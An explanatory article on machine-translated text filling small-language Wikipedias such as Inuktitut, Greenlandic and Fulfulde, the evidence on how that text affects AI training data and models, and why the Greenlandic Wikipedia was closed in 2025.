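# Machine-translated articles in small-language Wikipedias and the Wikimedia Foundation's response

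## How machine-translated articles fill small-language Wikipedias

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia with more than 340 language editions, each with its own articles, editors and rules. There is no master text that the editions translate. Chen (2026) points out in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* that the Turkish, Korean and Polish editions, for example, grew largely on their own. Volunteers write the articles. They also settle disputes by consensus and make their own rules, often modelled on the English edition's, according to a guide in The Signpost (2025), the volunteers' independent newspaper.

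The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation hosts the editions, raises the money, builds the software, sets the terms of use and employs legal and research staff. It rarely intervenes in how an edition is run unless someone breaks those terms, abuses several editions at once or endangers editors. The Language Committee, a group of volunteers, handles requests to open and close editions, subject to the Foundation's Board of Trustees. New editions begin in the Incubator, a site where people write trial articles in their language before it gets its own edition. Useful content from closed editions also goes there. The edition in Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, came out of the Incubator, which Wikimedia Norge celebrated in *From the incubator to the world*.

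*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with few exceptions, anyone can edit an article and the edit goes live without prior review. Checking comes afterwards, when a reader notices a mistake and corrects it or complains to somebody who will. This works only if there are readers who know the language and are willing to edit.

Small-language Wikipedias have few active writers, and the number of speakers is a poor guide to how many. In *Wikipedia som indikator og motor for språkleg revitalisering*, a set of Norwegian slides on small editions, Trond Trosterud (2015) listed two active writers for Moksha, a language of Russia with 200,000 speakers, and 29 for Faroese, which has 66,000 speakers.

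### One article in Inuktitut

Yuet Man Lee, a teacher in Vancouver, had edited the English Wikipedia for about a decade when he decided to help a smaller edition. He thought it would be good to have some of his English articles in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Arctic Canada. He could not write Inuktitut, so he translated them with Google Translate and ChatGPT and posted the results. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, September 2025) describes his case and brought the problem of machine-translated articles in small-language Wikipedias to wide attention.

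Lee could check only that the output looked like Inuktitut. A machine translator nearly always produces text in the right script and of about the right length, whether or not a speaker could make sense of it. Someone who doesn't read the language can see that the headings are in place and the links work. Lee wondered whether the grammar was correct, and he left a note on one article that the translation was rough. He then published the text, which no editor had to approve first.

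Lee doubted that anybody would notice the article, since hardly anybody does on the smaller editions, but he also thought somebody might see it and fix it. He had some reason to think so, because he had earlier added articles to the edition in Tatar, which several million people speak, and someone there eventually corrected at least one of them. Nobody edited the Inuktitut article. Lee told Judah that people from the bigger editions bring a certain arrogance, assuming that others will tidy up. He had come to think that the whole thing may have been a bad idea, partly because he had not considered that AI systems might learn from his text.

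Lee acted in good faith and was more careful than he needed to be, but he had no second person to help him. Producing the article took him little effort, while a speaker who wanted to repair it would have had to work out what each garbled sentence meant, probably by finding the English original, and then rewrite it.

Even a large community of speakers can fall behind on reviewing when text becomes this easy to produce. Song and colleagues studied the Korean edition, where editors built their own AI tool, WikiVault, and used it mainly to translate articles from English. In its first ten months, only 55 people used it, most of them experienced editors who read Korean well, but they produced 11.1% of the edition's new articles and 27.0% of its added content. Reviewers could not keep up, so the community organised extra rounds of checking and eventually limited the tool. The Inuktitut edition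 has no comparable pool of editors to do that checking or set such limits.

One reason more speakers don't contribute is schooling. In his slides, Trosterud contrasts Russia, where minority children studied their mother tongue as a school subject, with Western Europe, where his own generation of minority speakers never learned to write theirs. Where schools taught the language, every speaker is a potential editor. *A restricted freedom of choice* (Trosterud 2012), an article on the digital tools that minority languages lack, gives another reason. Speakers of these languages are usually bilingual, and will mostly read a majority-language text in the original rather than risk an imperfect machine translation. Trosterud was writing about translation in general, but the point also applies to Wikipedia. A person who reads both English and Inuktitut has little reason to open a rough Inuktitut copy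 of an English article, yet only such a person could correct it.

Small size alone does not cause a Wikipedia to fill with machine-translated articles. Inari Saami has about 400 to 450 speakers, yet *The Inari Saami Wikipedia* (2021) describes its revival as one of the most successful in the world. The community had already set up "language nests", nurseries where children hear only Inari Saami, and had taught the language to key members of the middle generation, so its Wikipedia had a community of speakers behind it from the start.

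### From dictionaries to translators

Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, uses the term "Wikipedia hijackers" for people who write in editions whose languages they don't know. According to Judah's report, he believes they were active long before the current AI systems, and that they used dictionaries then and use machine translators now.

Trosterud's own slides from a decade earlier support the first half of that claim, though in a much friendlier tone. He sorted the writers of the small editions in Russia into natives, emigrants and "guest workers". One prolific guest worker had explained how to write in an unknown language: "Copy text from model articles + Dictionary + Grammar = Simple sentences and Definitions." Trosterud thought the guest workers had done a better job in these editions than in many other places. He added that, with so few writers, whether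 an edition turned out well or badly was partly chance.

Someone who uses a dictionary and a grammar book to write articles in a language they don't know works slowly, produces simple sentences, and learns a little of the language along the way. This method more or less limits them to short articles. With a machine translator, a person who knows nothing of the language can post long paragraphs on any subject in an afternoon.

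Non-speakers could do serious damage even without AI. An American who was not a native Scots speaker began editing Scots Wikipedia at age 12 and edited tens of thousands of articles over seven years. Gizmodo reported that the teenager had acted in good faith and had little oversight until a Reddit post exposed the problem in 2020.

Bots, programs that create pages automatically, had also been padding small editions for years. The Signpost reviewed a 2021 study of the Wikipedias in Low German and five other European minority languages. The Low German edition grew from 27,342 articles in January 2018 to 85,467 in March 2021, while its active users rose only from 52 to 70. In five of the six editions, bots had generated more than half of the articles. The reviewer found merit in the study but noted that its publisher has a reputation as predatory. Unlike machine translation, a bot typically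 inserts data, such as a village's population, into a fixed sentence, so the grammar may be fine if a speaker wrote that sentence. Bot articles tend to be repetitive and have almost no references. They are another reason an edition's article count is a poor measure of whether anybody is writing in the language.

Motives also vary. Lee was curious and wanted to help, but others work for pay. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors had restricted a number of contributors who were being paid to translate articles into other languages with AI. The editors had found errors that the AI introduced. This case is not specific to small languages, and it came to light because editors were in a position to notice.

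### Why translators do badly in Greenlandic

Roughly 50,000 people speak Greenlandic, which is closely related to Inuktitut. The Greenlandic Wikipedia filled up with machine-translated text before the decision to close it. The language also illustrates why machine translators produce such poor results.

A Greenlandic word begins with a stem, can take a long string of suffixes, and finishes with an ending that marks, among other things, who the subject is. One word can do the work of an English sentence. *Tusaanngitsuusaartuaannarsinnaanngivipputit* means "you simply cannot pretend not to hear all the time", and it comes apart like this:

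| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tusaa- | hear (the stem) |
| -nngit- | not |
| -suusaar- | pretend to |
| -tuaannar- | all the time |
| -sinnaa- | be able to |
| -nngi- | not |
| -vip- | really, simply |
| -putit | you (ending of a statement) |

Each suffix modifies what comes before it. The first "not" negates "hear", and the second negates the ability to keep pretending. Without the second, the word would mean nearly the opposite, that you really can pretend all the time not to hear. The parts also change form where they meet, which is why "not" appears in two forms. A translator has to choose the right parts, put them in the right order and adjust their forms to fit. An English sentence with one wrong word is often still readable, but a Greenlandic sentence may be a single word, so one mistake can make all of it unreadable.

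Translation software learns from examples, and examples of such words hardly repeat. Trosterud explained in 2012, writing about the statistical systems of the time, that the richer a language's word forms, the less likely a system is to see the same form again and learn how to handle it. He cited a 2005 comparison of 110 systems trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament, covering every pairing of 11 languages in both directions. Researchers scored each system by how close its output came to a human translation. Translations into Finnish, the only language in the set with complex words (a Finnish verb has over a thousand forms), were markedly the worst, with scores about half those of the others. Translations from Finnish lagged far less, since a machine can interpret complicated words more easily than it can produce them.

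Machine translators now use neural networks, which split words into fragments and can assemble forms that weren't in their training text. This improves on what Trosterud described, but the networks still need text to learn how the fragments combine. For Finnish, they had years of parliamentary debates with professional translations, while Greenlandic is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text to learn from. Greenlandic's many possible word forms make this shortage worse, because a language with more forms needs more examples to cover them.

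According to the same article, machine translation can help a reader get the gist of a foreign text or help a writer produce text in another language. Clumsy output is good enough for the first purpose if it is understandable and not misleading. For the second, Trosterud argued, a system must be good enough that a professional translator would rather correct its output than start from nothing. He called Google Translate and similar systems a poor starting point for producing text in minority languages, and preferred systems that linguists build from explicit grammar rules, above all for translating between closely related languages. Wikipedia is a particularly bad place for gist-quality output because writing an encyclopedia article falls under the second purpose, and in a case like Lee's the output is published without a professional translator correcting it.

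### How much of the text is machine-made

Judah's report contains the most widely quoted figures. They come from different people and measure different things.

| Edition | What the figure says | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four African-language editions | 40 to 60% of articles are uncorrected machine translations | Estimates by volunteers who work on them |
| Fulfulde | About 60% of articles | One editor's estimate |
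| Inuktitut | More than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contain such text | The magazine's own audit |
| Hawaiian | 35% of the words on some pages are incomprehensible | Report by one scholar, Noah Ha'alilio Solomon |

The report gives no sampling method for any of these figures, so there is no way to tell how far off the African estimates might be, or whether two volunteers looking at the same edition would have agreed. Editors who regularly repair bad articles may overestimate how common such articles are. The figures also can't represent small editions in general, because a journalist investigating a problem naturally goes to the editions that have it.

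Only the Inuktitut figure rests on an audit. It leaves out the shortest pages and counts a page even if only one paragraph is machine-translated, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the Inuktitut edition is machine-made. The Hawaiian figure covers incomprehensible words on certain pages, and these are not proof of machine translation, since an enthusiast with a dictionary can produce them too.

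The figures show only that people who know these languages, in places as far apart as West Africa and Hawaii, found a great deal of text in their own editions that no competent speaker would have written. This happened even in languages with many speakers. Fulfulde, also called Fula, has about 24 million speakers, and Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, also has millions. Lucy Iwuala, who contributes to the Igbo edition, described the same problem to Judah. Solomon, who teaches Hawaiian at the University of Hawaiʻi, sees the harm as readers mistaking the broken Hawaiian they may find on Wikipedia for the real language, which nearly died out and has recovered through decades of work.

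In an earlier survey, *Migration of Small and Endangered Languages into the Wikipedia*, Hoenen and Rahn (2021) examined the smallest editions as they stood in 2019, including those in Inuktitut and Fula. The 36 larger editions in their sample averaged 786 articles. Hoenen and Rahn found very few odd pages, which they attributed to bots or to people experimenting, perhaps with automatic translation. One, in the edition in Ndonga, a language of southern Africa, was about the Polish village of Nowy Dwór Królewski and consisted of a title and two pictures. But they worked mostly from titles and categories, so they could have missed nonsensical text under sensible titles. They also said it was unclear how much outsiders had written.

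Counts from 2026 are more reliable but narrower in scope. Chen selected 150 concepts, including democracy, karma and the chemical elements, and compared how 20 editions cover them. The Swahili edition had usable articles on only 106 of them (71%), while every other edition had at least 89%. Of those 106 articles, 44 (41.5%) came from bots or from Content Translation, Wikipedia's built-in translation tool. The count shows where articles came from but doesn't measure their quality, since a Swahili speaker may have corrected all 44. It is also limited to the subjects Chen selected, in an edition far larger than the Inuktitut one.

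This count and the Korean one were possible because the tools left traces. WikiVault, for example, tags every edit made with it. Pasting in text from ChatGPT or Google Translate, as Lee did, normally leaves no such mark in an article's history, so a count of tagged edits will miss that text.

The obvious alternative is software that recognises machine translation from the text alone. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tested such detectors on high- and low-resource languages, across three subject areas and several translation systems. Detectors trained on one kind of text or one translation system often failed on another, particularly in low-resource languages and on translation systems absent from their training data. Splitting longer passages into chunks helped in many settings but did not solve the problem. A reliable figure for Inuktitut or Fulfulde would therefore still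 require fluent readers to check a random sample of pages.

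## What the text does to AI systems trained on it

AI systems learn languages from text that their developers collect, some of it from Wikipedia. Judah's report raised the possibility of a feedback loop, in which AI systems learn from faulty translations in a small-language Wikipedia and people then use those systems to produce more faulty translations.

The loop occurs only if Wikipedia makes up a large share of the language's training data, the faulty pages survive developers' data cleaning, those pages make the resulting system worse at the language, and people use that system to write more Wikipedia pages. The evidence is good for some of these conditions and limited for others, and much of it comes from languages other than the ones Judah wrote about.

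### How much of the training data is Wikipedia

Judah's report cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training data for AI translation of some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. It also cites researchers who found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

The second figure almost certainly comes from Körner, Helfer and colleagues (2022), in *Crawling Under-Resourced Languages*. They run a portal where anyone can submit the addresses of websites in a language with little digital text. A program visits each site for up to six hours, extracts the text and discards whatever is in another language. Between 2016 and 2022, users submitted 202 crawling jobs for 134 languages, and for 27 of those languages all the text came from Wikipedia.

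This means only that nobody had yet submitted another working site; other text may have existed online. After language experts got in touch about Rundi, a language of Burundi, its collection grew from about 3,000 sentences to 17,361. Users had submitted 184 web addresses for Xhosa, and Wikipedia supplied only 8% of its sentences. Körner and colleagues also noticed that text in these languages is often on sites registered in countries where nobody speaks them natively, so finding it takes someone who speaks the language.

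The 2020 estimate is harder to trace to a study, so it is unclear which text it covered. It very likely no longer holds, at least for Yoruba. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that gave existing language models further training in African languages, used three collections of Yoruba text, the largest of which has 99 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues audited the Yoruba Wikipedia for *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), almost 60% of its 33,819 articles were exact duplicates, many containing only the word *Ìtokasí* ("reference"). The remaining 13,500 or so would have to average about 3,700 tokens each to fill half of the largest collection, whereas the median article in the German edition has 317 words.

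Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, sorted almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, into 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of these combinations, more than half of the documents came from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, with the Bible making up most of that share. Wikipedia's own share is small for most languages. These are shares of documents rather than of words, and about a third of the combinations have no more than 100 documents. The Bible's share may be somewhat inflated, because the software that recognises languages often had only Bible text to learn from.

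For Yiddish, which has roughly a million speakers, a determined search for text reduced Wikipedia's share of the collection to 0.3%. *MAMELOSHNLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) assembled 915 million words, of which 2.77 million came from Wikipedia. Nearly 80% came from a library of more than 12,000 digitised books. Even without the books, Wikipedia would make up only 1.4%, because Yiddish speakers also write a great deal in online forums. Many small languages have neither a library like that nor busy forums.

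Text that makes up a small share of the training data can still affect a model. Developers typically repeat text they consider good, such as books and Wikipedia articles, several times during training, as Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They may also repeat all their text in a language when they have little of it. The *AfriqueLLM* project used its Malagasy text four times and its Shona and Yoruba text five times, including any faulty pages.

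An invented example shows how much the loop depends on Wikipedia's share of a language's text. Suppose a language has 100 units of text, 60% of its Wikipedia text is faulty, and all its other text is clean. People then add new articles, all of them faulty, that expand the Wikipedia by 40%.

| Wikipedia's part of the text | Faulty before | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units of 100 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 120 (about 42%) |
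| 5 units of 100 | 3 of 100 (3%) | 5 of 102 (about 5%) |
| 5 units of 100, but training repeats them five times | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 25 of 130 (about 19%) |

In the first case, nearly half the text the system learns from is faulty, while in the second the same growth hardly matters. It is unknown which row is closest to the truth for Fulfulde or Inuktitut, and the assumption that all text outside Wikipedia is clean is too generous for many languages.

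### What gets through the filters

Before training, developers filter web text to remove gibberish, duplicates and text in the wrong language. They have often treated Wikipedia as the standard of good text for these filters. Penedo and colleagues, for example, set some of their cut-offs at the level that would remove the worst-scoring tenth of a language's Wikipedia, then applied those cut-offs to web text.

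This works less well when the Wikipedia is poor. They also listed each language's most common words so they could discard pages that contained too few of them, but some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words got onto the lists. A Wikipedia full of clumsy translations might likewise loosen the filter for clumsy translations elsewhere. The effect may be slight, though, since such rules are based on things like repeated words and punctuation at the ends of lines, and hardly at all on grammar.

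Tatariya and colleagues turned this kind of filter on Wikipedia itself. They applied three steps to every edition except English.

| Step | What it removes | Share of articles | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script filter | Characters from scripts the language does not officially use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact duplicates | Repeat copies of the same text | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates | Articles that differ only in details, such as a name or a number | 28.33% | 8.18% |

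Together, the filters removed about 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. Bots had written much of the removed material. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, and the search for near-duplicates alone removed 80% of them.

The script filter sometimes catches a failed translation. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one, which was easy to spot because Assamese does not use the Latin alphabet. Fulfulde and Greenlandic do, so leftover English in those editions would pass the filter. A wrong translation made up of real Fulfulde words would also pass, and Tatariya and colleagues acknowledge that such text is difficult to find without human readers.

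The paper's ranking of the editions, which sorts them into four tiers by how much text survived the filters, supports this. Fulfulde is in the top tier, although one of its editors estimates that about 60% of its articles are machine translations. Igbo is also in the top tier, and Inuktitut is in the second. Greenlandic is in the top tier too, but volunteers had probably deleted most of its pages by then. The paper takes the many small editions in the top tier as a sign of dedicated moderators, but there is another explanation for some of them. Someone who machine-translates a different English article each time produces no duplicates, and the result is in the right script, so these filters don't catch it.

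Machine-translated text also gets through the filters used on ordinary web text. Katz and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used dataset filtered from Common Crawl. They looked for websites that offered automatically generated versions of the same page in many languages, ran a second language identifier over the whole dataset, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand.

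| Yiddish documents in mC4 | Share |
|---|---|
| Genuine Yiddish from known sources | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 21.9% |
| Other, including fragments and pages in several languages | 6.2% |

A developer who downloaded this corpus, a standard, filtered collection of Yiddish web text, would have got a lot of machine translation with it. Katz and colleagues give 29.8% as a minimum, so the true share may be higher. Because the corpus is web text, not Wikipedia, the figure does not measure how much of the Yiddish Wikipedia is machine-made.

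Thompson and colleagues had found signs of the same thing across 90 languages, using web pages that Common Crawl gathered between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences into sets that were translations of one another. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. Translations of sentences in eight or more languages scored 68.3 on an automatic measure of quality, against 74.5 for those in two. The researchers took the lower quality as a strong sign that software had translated the most widespread sentences.

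In the ten languages with the least text, translated sentences existed in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues concluded that a large part of the web in smaller languages is machine-translated. Much of the text they traced began as low-quality English articles, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners, which someone had probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

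The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers measured quality only for pairs among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and inferred the rest from how widely sentences in smaller languages had spread. All 90 languages in the study are also among the most common on the web. The researchers did not expect the pattern to hold for languages that translation software did not yet support, because nobody could have mass-produced text in them. Once software supports such a language, the same mass production becomes possible.

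### Whether faulty text makes the models worse

As part of their audit of Wikipedia, Tatariya and colleagues trained small language models on the Wikipedias of 50 languages, once on the full text and once on what remained after filtering, and had them sort short texts by topic. In most languages the two versions scored within 0.05 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they also trained models on randomly picked articles, equal in number to those that survived the filters. These models did much worse, so the filters had mostly removed text that added little to performance. In the top tier, the full and filtered text both gave an average score of 0.61, while the random selection gave 0.51.

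Filtering improved the models for some languages. The Cebuano model rose from 0.39 to 0.51 after the filters removed most of the bot articles. But the model for Acehnese, a language of Indonesia with only about 13,000 articles, fell from 0.27 to 0.15 after the filters removed more than half of them. Even repetitive text seems to have been useful when there was so little to train on.

A second experiment gave XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, extra training on Wikipedias that were new to it. Here Acehnese did better with the filtered text, scoring 0.53 against 0.45. On a multiple-choice reading test in 17 languages, models trained on the full Wikipedias averaged 0.25, no better than guessing. Those trained on the filtered versions averaged 0.30, a real improvement but still a poor score, and only one language did worse.

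In the third experiment, they trained larger models on the 100 biggest Wikipedias together. Both versions averaged 0.25 on the reading test, so those scores don't show which is better. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the filtered version did slightly worse, scoring 0.43 against 0.44.

Models trained on filtered Wikipedias often did as well as those trained on the full text, and sometimes better. This finding is useful to developers, but it is only a loose test of the feedback loop. The filters mainly removed duplicates, bot articles and foreign scripts, so the faulty translations in an edition like Fulfulde would have stayed in both versions. The models were also designed to analyse text rather than write it. A model can classify an article as being about sport from a few key words, even if every sentence around them is ungrammatical, so this is a much easier test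 of what it has learned about grammar than writing a correct sentence.

The Yiddish project comes closer to that. Katz and colleagues took Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on their own collection. It then did better than five openly available models of similar size across a range of Yiddish tasks and wrote more natural Yiddish. The general-purpose models tended to write Yiddish that was too close to German and read like a translation.

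Cleaner text may well explain part of this improvement. But the new collection also had three times as many words as the whole Yiddish part of mC4, and most of it was literature, so its size or content could have helped too. The other models may have picked up their German-flavoured Yiddish from machine-translated web pages, or they may have been trained on so little Yiddish that they filled the gaps with German, a related language they handled better.

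None of these studies directly tested how the machine-translated articles affect a model. A direct test would train three otherwise identical models on Fulfulde: one with the machine-translated articles, one with only the articles that speakers had approved, and one with the full set after the bad articles were corrected. Speakers would then judge what each model wrote. The third model is needed because removing the bad articles also leaves less text to train on. The faulty articles may well do harm, since nothing in the training text marks which of two spellings or endings a speaker would accept. But a model could also learn some useful vocabulary from a rough translation when it has almost nothing else to learn from.

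### From the model back to Wikipedia

People do use these systems to write Wikipedia articles. Lee used Google Translate and ChatGPT to do this in Inuktitut, and Korean editors used their own tool on a much larger scale. But the loop reinforces itself only if the earlier faulty articles made the new ones worse.

Machine translation systems also change for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. Thompson and colleagues point out that machine translation improved dramatically over the preceding decade, and that much of the machine-translated text on the web is probably very poor because older systems produced it. A newer system might be trained on those old mistakes and still translate better than its predecessor because of better methods or text from other sources. Its articles would then contain fewer errors, and the loop would slow down. Finding out whether the loop is speeding up or slowing down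 in a given language would require following several generations of systems and the articles people made with them.

The best-known evidence for the loop is the errors these systems make. When Judah's report appeared in September 2025, neither Google Translate nor ChatGPT could count to ten in Greenlandic, and both mistranslated the names of months in Fulfulde. Numbers and months are among the first things a learner picks up, so a system that gets them wrong is unlikely to manage an encyclopedia article.

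These errors don't prove that bad Wikipedia pages were to blame. A system trained on only a little Greenlandic, all of it perfect, could make the same errors, particularly since the language packs so much into single words. A traceable mistake would be better evidence, such as an invented word that first appeared in machine-made articles and later in the output of a new translator. Leading AI systems have also changed several times since September 2025, so they may no longer make these errors.

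Whatever their cause, mistakes of this kind have already spread beyond Wikipedia. Judah's report describes faulty phrasebooks sold to people who want to learn small languages. A fluent speaker would see within a page or two that such a book was useless, but the beginners who buy it can't check it. They may memorise the phrases and repeat them to other learners, or write them online, where they can end up in the next collection of training data.

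## How the Greenlandic Wikipedia came to be closed

The Greenlandic Wikipedia began around 2003 and grew slowly. According to Wikimedia's news page, where volunteers record each edition's milestones, it did not reach 200 articles until July 2009. By about 2021 it had some 1,500, a respectable number for a language with so few speakers, but people who spoke Greenlandic had written almost none of them.

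Kenneth Wehr became the edition's administrator around that time, which let him delete pages. He grew up in Germany and had studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen, so he could read the articles, unlike most of the people who had posted them. According to Judah's report, Wehr found elementary grammatical mistakes, meaningless words, and an article that gave Canada's population as 41.

Wehr deleted most of the articles. Wikimedia's table of milestones still lists Greenlandic among the editions with at least 200 articles but fewer than 500, so at least two-thirds of the 1,500 must have gone. He then looked for Greenlandic speakers to write new articles, without success. Meanwhile, he kept deleting the machine-translated text that people continued to post.

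In late 2024 a request to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia appeared on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the editions discuss shared business. The Language Committee accepted it on 12 September 2025, and on 27 September ordinary users lost the ability to edit the encyclopedia.

### The closing policy

Closing an edition means locking it so that ordinary users cannot edit it. Deleting it is a separate step. Under the 2024 wording of the closing policy, a case begins with a proposal on Meta-Wiki and a period of public comment. The Language Committee then discusses the case without voting and gives a week's notice before any closure. The Board of Trustees has final authority.

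A proposal to close an edition can come from outside it. In December 2023, a notice on the Cree Wikipedia said that "a Meta user" had proposed closing it and invited its editors to support or oppose the idea on Meta-Wiki. The process can also be slow. The Cree edition closed nearly 22 months after that notice, on the same day as the Greenlandic edition, whose case took less than a year.

Only 16 of Wikipedia's 364 language editions are closed. Ten closed between 2007 and 2010, and each now holds at most eight articles. The next closure came in 2021, and Greenlandic was one of three editions closed in 2025.

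The Board can also close many wikis at once. In March 2026 it decided to end Wikinews, a sister project for volunteer journalism, in all 31 of its languages. Giardina reported in *Wikimedia Foundation is shutting down news project Wikinews* that a Foundation task force had recommended this in 2025 because of low readership, large gaps in coverage and doubts about the project's long-term relevance. Those reasons applied to the project as a whole, whereas a proposal to close one Wikipedia edition has to show what is wrong with that edition.

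Inactivity alone is not enough reason to close a wiki under the policy, which rests on the assumption that a small, quiet wiki does little harm if it stays open, because the spam it attracts gets blocked. A returning speaker can also start using an open wiki right away, so the policy favours waiting over closure.

### The committee's reasons

A committee member who signs as MF-W wrote the decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. It begins with the lack of a community. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, MF-W wrote, and there had been almost no growth in the last five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible.

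By itself, this is close to inactivity, which the policy rules out as a reason for closure. Many open editions have as little activity. In December 2026, the Farefare edition, in a language of Ghana and Burkina Faso, had 1,385 articles and two active users, and the Atikamekw edition, in a language of Quebec, had 2,083 articles and four. The active user counts include anyone who has recently made an edit, whether or not they know the language.

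The lack of growth is even weaker evidence. Wehr was deleting bad articles during most of those five years, so one would expect careful maintenance to leave the article count flat.

MF-W also cited a "seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland", which is the least supported of the reasons. The decision includes no survey, official statement or named critic as evidence, and MF-W qualified the claim with "seemingly". Few Greenlanders had contributed, but that doesn't necessarily mean they objected to the project.

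Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an article on inequalities between the languages used there, reports that legal documents are often in Danish and that inconsistent translation causes confusion. Greenlanders may therefore have mixed feelings about the Greenlandic Wikipedia, since they could reasonably want more text in Greenlandic but also resent another source of bad translations. The article treats its state as a digital example of the same marginalisation.

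The remaining reason, the risk of harm to the language, is the main one. According to MF-W, machine-generated text had often been nonsense that could misrepresent Greenlandic. This text came first from experimental Greenlandic machine translators and later from AI tools such as Google Translate.

This kind of text undermines the assumption behind the policy. A volunteer who looks after dozens of small wikis can spot an advertising link or a page of insults in English without knowing the local language, but only someone who reads Greenlandic can recognise bad Greenlandic. The edition had one such person, its sole active administrator. MF-W noted that this administrator had been monitoring and deleting the machine-made text, with no community to take over the work.

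The first and last reasons therefore depend on each other. A quiet edition can safely stay open if nobody fills it with nonsense, and an edition with a lot of nonsense can recover if enough speakers are repairing it. The Greenlandic Wikipedia kept receiving bad text and had one person to remove it. If Wehr had stopped, the edition would probably have filled with nonsense again without anyone noticing.

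The decision does not mention AI training. MF-W was concerned that the text would misrepresent the language. It could mislead any reader who took it for real Greenlandic, so the case for closure doesn't depend on whether the feedback loop exists.

### The case for keeping it open

The best argument against closure is that Wehr had already removed most of the harmful text while the edition was open. Administrators can delete bad pages without closing a wiki. In April 2026, for example, the Kannada edition of Wikisource, a library of source texts, stayed open when a local administrator's cleanup reduced it from just under 5,000 texts to under 2,000 within about a day.

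A milder remedy would have been to let only approved users create articles in the Greenlandic edition. This would have stopped people from pasting in text they couldn't read, and a speaker who turned up later would have needed only an administrator's permission to start writing. MF-W didn't discuss this option in the decision.

Greenlandic also has better prospects than many languages whose Wikipedias remain open. It is an official language taught in Greenland's schools, so by Trosterud's reasoning about schooling, it has tens of thousands of potential editors. Closing the edition makes it harder for them to start editing.

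But the edition had been open to those speakers for over twenty years, and only one or two had contributed. Restricting new articles would have reduced Wehr's workload, but someone who knew Greenlandic would still have had to approve the writers, and the edition would still have depended on one person. A restricted edition might have been worth trying for a year or two, but it would have needed new contributors to succeed in the long run, and Wehr had already tried to find them.

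### Inupiaq, Inuktitut and Nawat

Earlier proposals to close the Wikipedia editions in two related languages had failed, for Inupiaq in 2006 and Inuktitut in 2011. People who wanted to keep the edition in Inupiaq, an Inuit language of northern Alaska, had pointed to the Greenlandic edition as a hopeful precedent.

| Edition | Decision | What happened to the edition |
|---|---|---|
| Inupiaq | Kept in 2006 | Passed 500 articles in February 2023 |
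| Inuktitut | Kept in 2011 | Passed 500 articles in January 2021 |
| Greenlandic | Closed in September 2025 | Had fallen from some 1,500 articles to under 500 |
| Nawat | Opened in January 2026 | Grew from about 230 articles to 266 by December 2026 |

In 2006 the Greenlandic Wikipedia had fewer than 200 articles. Hardly any Greenlandic speakers ever joined it, but it seemed to be growing because outsiders were adding pages.

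The later growth of the other two editions is also weak evidence that keeping them was right. The Inuktitut edition took almost ten years after the decision to keep it to reach 500 articles, and Judah's report found machine-translated text in most of the edition's longer pages. An edition can gain articles and still end up in much the same state as the Greenlandic one.

By contrast, articles in Nawat, a language of El Salvador with far fewer speakers than Greenlandic, spent 16 years in the Incubator before the language got its own edition. That edition opened for editing on 30 January 2026 with about 230 articles, roughly as many as the Greenlandic edition had after Wehr's deletions. By December it had 16 active users.

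The Greenlandic edition never went through such a trial because it started before the Incubator existed. A long stay there gives volunteers time to show that they will write in the language, and lets reviewers see who they are before the text appears under Wikipedia's name. It is also hard on volunteers, and most of the original writers could lose interest over sixteen years. A Greenlandic revival would now have to begin in the Incubator.

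No Wikipedia edition other than the Greenlandic one has closed since 27 September 2025, and six new ones opened between January and July 2026. Wikimedia's news page records that the Kyrgyz edition of Wikibooks, a textbook project, closed in January 2026, but the announcement refers only to a closure discussion and doesn't mention AI text.

The reasoning for closing the Greenlandic edition also would not easily apply to a larger edition with the same problem. The Fulfulde edition passed 15,000 articles in February 2026 and, if its editor's estimate is right, holds far more machine-translated text than the Greenlandic one ever did. But it has editors who know the language and can recognise bad translations, and closing it would remove their work too.

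### What closure changes

A closed edition normally stays readable. The Ndonga Wikipedia closed in January 2010, but Hoenen and Rahn could still examine its pages as they stood in 2019. The 31 editions of Wikinews became read-only in May 2026, and their articles also remain available.

Closing a wiki sometimes involves emptying it. Wikimedia's notice about the Kyrgyz Wikibooks describes it as "mostly emptied and locked to prevent further editing". The Greenlandic Wikipedia now has no articles at its old address, which fits MF-W's instruction to move any remaining content to the Incubator for future use.

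The closure did not end all writing in Greenlandic on Wikimedia's sites, because people can still edit pages in the Incubator, which is a test area. They could also post machine-translated articles there, but fewer readers will come across them, and the articles are less likely to pass for finished encyclopedia entries.

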